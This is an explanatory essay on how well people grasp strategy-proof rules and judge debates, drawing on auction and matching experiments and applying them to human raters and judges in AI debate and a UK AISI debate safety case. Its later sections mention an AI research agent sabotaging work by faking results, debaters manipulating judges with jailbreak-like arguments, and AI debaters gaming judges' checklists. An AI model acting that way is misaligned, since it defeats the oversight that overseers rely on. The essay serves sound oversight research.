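Of the people who were taught the steps, 76% worked out a full assignment correctly at the first attempt. But they understood little more about why it is in their interest to rank honestly than people who had learned nothing about the procedure. The most successful explanation left out the calculation. People were told only that the other participants' rankings determine which prizes they can get, and that they receive whichever of those they ranked highest.

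The better explanation changed people's understanding more than their behaviour. Honest play differed only modestly between the groups, and even in the best group about four rankings in ten were wrong. Individual test scores may explain why. People who scored above roughly 75–80% ranked honestly in most or nearly all rounds, while those who scored lower did so about half the time, whatever their score. An explanation that raises the average from 54% to 62% may therefore change behaviour very little if few people cross the threshold. We can't be sure that understanding caused the honest play, since attentive people probably do better at both the test and the game, and people took the test after playing.

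Some oversight protocols could use a menu description. Suppose three raters score how cautious a chatbot should be and the developer takes the median. The developer could tell each rater, "The other two scores set a range. The result will be the point in that range closest to your score." If the others report 2 and 5, a rater whose ideal is 9 gets 5 and can see that exaggerating won't raise the result. This works only when each rater prefers results closer to her ideal. An average has no such description because it isn't strategy-proof, and neither does the decision of when to inspect, because it has no dominant strategy. A menu description also doesn't help a debate judge, who isn't choosing an outcome for herself.

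### Telling people that honesty is best

Gonczarowski and colleagues gave no advice because they wanted to know what people understood, not whether they would obey. In an experiment at Osaka University that did give advice, groups of three students bid for two identical units in a Vickrey auction, the version of the second-price auction for several units. Some received a sheet saying that they would earn the most by bidding their true values, whatever the others bid, and asking them to consider whether this was true. Honest bids rose from 21% to 47%.

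To test whether people were simply obeying, the experimenters gave the same advice in an auction where winners pay their own bids. The advice is false there, and honest bids rose only from 6% to 8%, so obedience explains little of the improvement in the Vickrey auction. However, the false advice was easy to see through, because a winner who bids her full value must pay all of it and can never make a profit. People might well follow bad advice that sounded more plausible.

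The advice also left 45% of bids above value. It helped most among students who had answered every question about the rules correctly. After the advice, 52% of their bids were honest, compared with 36% of the other students' bids.

People have good reasons to distrust such advice. According to *Designing Simple Mechanisms*, the clearinghouse for American medical graduates once told applicants that honest rankings were in their interest, although its algorithm didn't guarantee this. Google made a similar false claim about its early advertising auctions. Both mistakes were apparently unintentional. The clearinghouse has since changed its algorithm, and simulations suggest that an applicant now has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of being able to gain by misreporting. The clearinghouse prominently advises applicants to be honest, but in one survey 17% said they hadn't been.

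An organisation that oversees AI systems could easily repeat the clearinghouse's mistake. If it averages raters' scores, a rater can gain by exaggerating, so it would be false to tell her that she can't. Publishing a proof doesn't fully protect against this kind of error, since the first version of the main theorem about prover-estimator debate was also wrong. A menu description requires less trust because the participant can follow the argument herself, though she still has to trust that the organisers are describing the rules they use.

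### Practice before playing

Serizawa, Shimada and Tse (2024), in *Toward an Understanding of Insincere Bidding in a Vickrey Auction Experiment*, looked for a way to teach people that honest bidding is best without advising them to do it. They gave 184 students at Osaka a quiz on the rules of a Vickrey auction, then one of two versions of a second quiz. In one version, students took the part of a bidder with known values and worked out which of six possible bids earned the most against various rivals. The last question covered three sets of rival bids at once, and only the honest bid was best against all three. The other version gave similar practice in calculating profits but never asked which bid was best. All the students then heard an explanation of the answers.

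The table shows the share of honest bids over the next 20 rounds.

| Rivals | Ordinary second quiz | Second quiz with hints |
|---|---|---|
| Other students | 25% | 49% |
| Computers bidding at random | 33% | 62% |

Most students scored perfectly on the first quiz, so they knew the rules, but without the hints more than half of their bids against other students were still too high. This matches what Gonczarowski and colleagues found about knowing the steps of deferred acceptance. Playing against computers also helped, but less than the hints did, so spite and guesswork about rivals can't be the main cause of the errors.

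Among students who made mistakes on the second quiz and then faced computers, those with hints bid honestly 17% of the time and those without hints 25%. Serizawa and colleagues report this difference as statistically significant, but they count every bid as a separate observation. Judging by the numbers of bids, the comparison involves only 11 students with hints and three without, far too few to conclude that hints do harm.

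The quiz worked about as well as the advice had in the earlier experiment, and in both cases about half of the bids against other people were still wrong. Nobody tested whether the students remembered the lesson a month later or could apply it to different rules.

### Criteria and feedback for judges

A bidder can learn that honesty is her best strategy and rely on it, but a judge has to work out each new case. In *Blinking on the Bench*, Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich (2007) gave trial judges hypothetical legal problems and a short reasoning test in which the tempting answers are wrong. They argue from the results that judges decide mostly by intuition and sometimes override it by deliberating. Experience didn't make the judges more reflective, since long-serving judges did no better on the reasoning test than newer ones.

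Guthrie and colleagues blame poor feedback. They use the psychologist Robin Hogarth's distinction between "kind" settings, where people quickly find out whether they were right, and "wicked" ones, where they don't. A tennis player sees at once where the ball lands, but an emergency doctor who sends a patient to another ward may never hear what happened. Similarly, a judge who releases a defendant before trial may not learn whether he turned up. Appeals don't solve this, because they are rare and slow, and are often decided on other issues.

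Guthrie and colleagues propose reforms that include more time for decisions, written reasons, training in statistics, checklists, and reviews of a sample of past cases by visiting judges. They based these proposals on psychological research and didn't test them in courts. Checklists have helped doctors and pilots, who may forget a step they know well. A debate judge could use one to remind her to check the disputed claim herself and to see whether the other side has answered it. But a checklist can't supply expertise she lacks, and if AI debaters train against judges who all use the same one, they may learn to satisfy every item with a false argument.

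Having to give written reasons improves people's judgment on some tasks and worsens it on others. In one experiment that Guthrie and colleagues cite, people who had to give reasons got better at estimating the length of the Amazon but worse at predicting which advertisements others would like. In another, people who explained their preferences among strawberry jams agreed less with expert tasters. A debate judge decides a question of fact, so it makes sense to ask her for reasons. But asking raters to justify which of two chatbot replies they like could change the preference the developer wants to measure.

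Organisers can help debate judges learn from experience by mixing in debates with known answers and telling judges immediately whether they were right. This should correct overconfidence and careless reading, at least on questions like the ones they practised on.

### AI assistance for raters

AI systems can help people oversee other AI systems in two ways. Developers can send each case to a person or an AI, whichever is more likely to get it right, or they can give the person an AI assistant that finds evidence and points out flaws.

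Dividing cases between people and AI systems works when they fail on different ones. Suppose an AI rater is confident about 80% of cases and right on 95% of those, but right on only 60% of the rest. Human raters are right on 75% of both groups. The AI rater alone scores 88%. If it keeps the cases it is confident about and people take the others, the total rises to 91%. This gain depends on the AI rater's confidence being a good guide to its accuracy, because people don't review the cases it is confident about and so can't correct its mistakes there, even on the cases that matter.

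The danger of giving raters an assistant is that they may rely on it too much. Suppose a rater working alone catches 70% of errors and an assistant flags 60%. If she keeps looking just as hard and their misses are independent, together they catch 88%. But if she assumes that anything the assistant doesn't flag is fine, they catch only 60%, which is worse than she would do alone.

Earlier experiments show signs of this. Recchia and colleagues found that people who researched GPT-4's answers using a list of questions it had supplied did no better than if they had accepted every answer. In one of Elasky and colleagues' pairings, an AI judge did much less of its own checking when a critic was present. An assistant that only shows the rater the relevant passage is probably safer than one that gives a verdict. Asking raters to answer before they see the assistant's answer would also show how often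 they change their minds and whether they are right to. Neither precaution helps if the assistant and the system it checks share blind spots, which seems likely when both are copies of one model.

### A test before relying on a protocol

None of these changes works well enough for a designer to assume that it will succeed in a new setting. The following test is assembled here from the evidence in these experiments, and nobody has yet tried it as a whole. A designer would measure five things, using the kind of people who will do the real work:

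1. Comprehension. Can people say what would have happened if they had answered differently?
2. The share of correct play on cases with known answers.
3. The cost of the mistakes people make.
4. Whether different people make the same mistakes.
5. How all of this changes when an opponent is trying to cause mistakes.

Comprehension is worth testing first because it is easy to measure and shows what to fix. If people fail the comprehension questions, the designer can try another explanation. If they pass and still choose badly, they may lack expertise or want something the designer didn't expect, like the people in Danz and colleagues' experiment who preferred a decent chance of a prize either way. Questions about the rules aren't enough, since the Osaka students answered them almost perfectly and then overbid.

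Designers need to measure separately how often people play correctly when the AI system is wrong, because otherwise a judge who agrees with everything gets a good score. For reward reporting, where nobody knows the right answers, designers can assign preferences to the people being tested, as Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues did in their driving game.

This measurement also shows how accurate a protocol's judge must be. In the three-round debate with a sensitivity limit of 4, organisers could be sure of telling an honest debater from a liar only if the judge was consistently wrong on fewer than one question in 128. To be 95% confident of that, they would have to see her answer about 380 randomly chosen questions without a mistake. For ten rounds, they would need about six million. A test could plausibly show that a judge is accurate enough for three rounds, but some other argument would be needed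 for ten.

Some mistakes do far more harm than others. A bidder who slightly overbids in a second-price auction usually loses nothing, while an auditor who inspects 24% of jobs when deterrence requires 25% may lose nearly everything the inspections were meant to protect. Designers should record how each mistake affected the outcome, because a protocol with many harmless errors can be better than one with a few disastrous ones.

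A designer can check whether judges make the same mistakes by giving them the same questions. If two judges are each wrong on 10% of questions and their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong on about 1%. If both are wrong on 8%, the second judge catches only a fifth of the first one's mistakes. Adding a different kind of judge would then help more than adding similar ones.

The opponent is the hardest part to set up. The person or AI system in this role needs many attempts, feedback on what worked, and a reward for each mistake it causes. Barnes and colleagues planned to offer bounties for causing mistakes. Gould and colleagues' method, which generates several speeches and keeps the most persuasive, is a cheap way to automate the opponent. The designer should then repeat the second, third and fourth measurements on the questions the opponent chose.

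### What the debate safety case needs

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* concerns an AI agent that does AI research inside a company and might sabotage it, for example by faking results. Debate training is supposed to make the agent honest, which here means giving correct answers. The argument rests on four claims:

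1. Training has taught the agent to play the debate game about as well as it can.
2. An agent that plays this well gives wrong answers in at most a small share of cases.
3. The error rate stays low in use, because the company keeps debating the agent's answers and retraining it.
4. So few errors can't cause an unacceptable outcome.

Human input matters most for the second claim. Because an AI system stands in for the human judges, a developer has to show both that people's systematic errors are limited and that the simulation copies people accurately. To show that errors are limited, Buhl and colleagues suggest trial debates and comparisons with known answers in fields like mathematics. Where there are no known answers, developers could at least look for familiar biases. They acknowledge that good judgement in mathematics may not carry over to other fields, that people may have biases nobody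 has identified, and that nobody knows how many errors would be acceptable. They expect good human input to be one of the hardest parts of the case.

The five measurements would supply some of this evidence. The second, fourth and fifth bear directly on systematic error, and developers would have to repeat them with the simulated judge, which could have faults that no person has. The third helps determine how few errors are enough, which also depends on the fourth claim. Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions on a job and 1% of them are bad in ways the judge can't see. The sketch assumes the worst about those ten actions, so the job is safe if effective sabotage takes 50 bad actions but not if it takes five.

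Shared errors would also weaken one of the sketch's safeguards. The company uses the agent's final research paper only if it passes several separate debates, but a kind of flaw that judges always miss would get through all of them.

When UK AISI published the sketch online, one reader worried that debate would push judges, real or simulated, towards questions unlike any they had considered before. A person might then answer in confusion, or one debater might find a strange argument that works on people much as a jailbreak works on a chatbot. Another reader doubted that two superhuman debaters would convey subtle truths to the judge, and expected both to try to manipulate the judge instead. A UK AISI team member replied that they were also unsure about this, but that narrowing the dispute should help honesty, because a debater can lose on a single inconsistency and can't hide it among many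 other claims.

To handle unfamiliar questions, UK AISI proposed assuming that people are mostly right about ordinary questions and designing protocols that report uncertainty when a debate moves too far from them. The team compared this to Newtonian physics, which is wrong at very high speeds but still useful because physicists know the conditions under which they have tested it. An overseer could similarly decline to answer questions outside the range where human judgement has proved reliable. This would limit what people could get from the AI system, and the team acknowledged that the limit might be too great a disadvantage if competitors didn't accept it.

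The first critic's response was that nobody can say where that range ends. Physicists can describe theirs by speed, size and energy, but no equivalent is known for human judgement, especially in philosophy, where people accept bad arguments and are then hard to talk out of them. The sketch avoids part of this problem by excluding questions about values, but the problem also arises in arithmetic. Many people correctly think that 97 is prime but wrongly think that 91 is too. Someone who doesn't know that 91 is 7 × 13 would have no reason to put the two numbers in different categories, and a test that included only 97 would give her judge a perfect score.
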